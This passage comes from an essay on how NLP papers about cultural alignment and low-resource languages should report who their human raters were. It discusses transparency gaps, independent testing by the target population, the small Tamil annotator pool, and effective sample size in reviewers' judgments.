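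**Missing information in a paper doesn't show that good practice was absent.** In their audit, Kunilovskaya and colleagues explicitly decline to draw that inference and call the missing information a transparency gap. The narrower sentences in the table are compatible with this, because "whose raters are unknown" doesn't imply that anyone did anything wrong.

Readers still can't credit a paper for care it doesn't describe. Even if half of the teams that didn't describe their raters had recruited excellent native ones, readers couldn't tell which teams those were. The objection does affect the remedy, because a team that used suitable raters and kept notes can restore the broader claim by adding a paragraph, while a team that used unsuitable raters would have to collect new judgments.

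Independent testing by the target population could largely replace a record of the training data for claims about how well a model fits that population. If a broad sample of Iranians accepts the replies, a company that wants to use the model in Iran has better evidence than any description of the training raters could provide. The test items should be new, because without a training record nobody can check whether old ones were in the training data. The result covers only the situations tested, so a record would still help in designing the test. If it showed that nobody over 60 had rated the training data, the testers would know to recruit older people.

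Independent testing cannot replace provenance records for claims about why the tuning worked. A thousand Iranian judges could establish that the model had improved, but not whether the improvement came from native raters, a better teacher model or twelve examples of how to answer the question.

### Reviewing small-language teams fairly

Reviewers could use the table to check the main claim of an abstract, looking for the record that supports each part. If a record is missing, they can ask for the narrower claim instead of recommending rejection. Rewording isn't enough when the missing record concerns the paper's main contribution. For example, a paper entitled "Native preferences improve cultural alignment" has to establish who the native speakers were and compare them with another group.

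None of this requires a large annotator pool, and a reviewer who insisted on 50 annotators would have prevented Chakravarthi and colleagues from creating their dataset. They sent their Tamil task to many LGBT+ societies in Tamil Nadu and received very few responses. Even Tamil speakers in Europe and the United States refused, fearing that others would assume they were LGBT+. More than 20 annotators dropped out after two forms, and seven people ended up labelling the Tamil and mixed Tamil-English comments.

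The team could still describe those seven people in a small table and explain why there weren't more. The table gives a total of four annotators for Tamil, but the rows for gender, education and schooling each add up to five. A reviewer can ask about this mismatch only because the team published the figures.

A modest test can also support a useful claim. About 300 independent judgments are enough to estimate an acceptance rate of 74% to within 5 points either way. If a team can find only 30 people and each judges ten replies, the judgments aren't independent, because some people are stricter than others. With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's verdicts, the 300 judgments are worth

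$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{300}{1+(10-1)\times 0.1}\approx 158$$

independent ones, and the margin grows to about 7 points. A rise from 52% to 74% would still be clear. The margin covers only chance, so if all 30 people are students, the claim should be about students.

Reviewers should also accept a good reason for missing information. Bean and colleagues include human raters' demographics in their benchmark checklist, but they don't expect every paper to satisfy every item, and they ask authors to explain any they skip. Kunilovskaya and colleagues add that researchers shouldn't have to collect sensitive details to meet reporting rules when this is unnecessary or unsafe. For the Tamil annotators, "not recorded, to protect the annotators" would have been a good answer to a question about their home towns.

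Reviewers would have to be just as strict with large English datasets. MLMA has 5,647 English tweets with five annotators each, while LTEDI has 4,161 Tamil comments labeled by a handful of people who were hard to find. Under this rule, the Tamil team could make the more specific claim about whose judgments its classifier learned.
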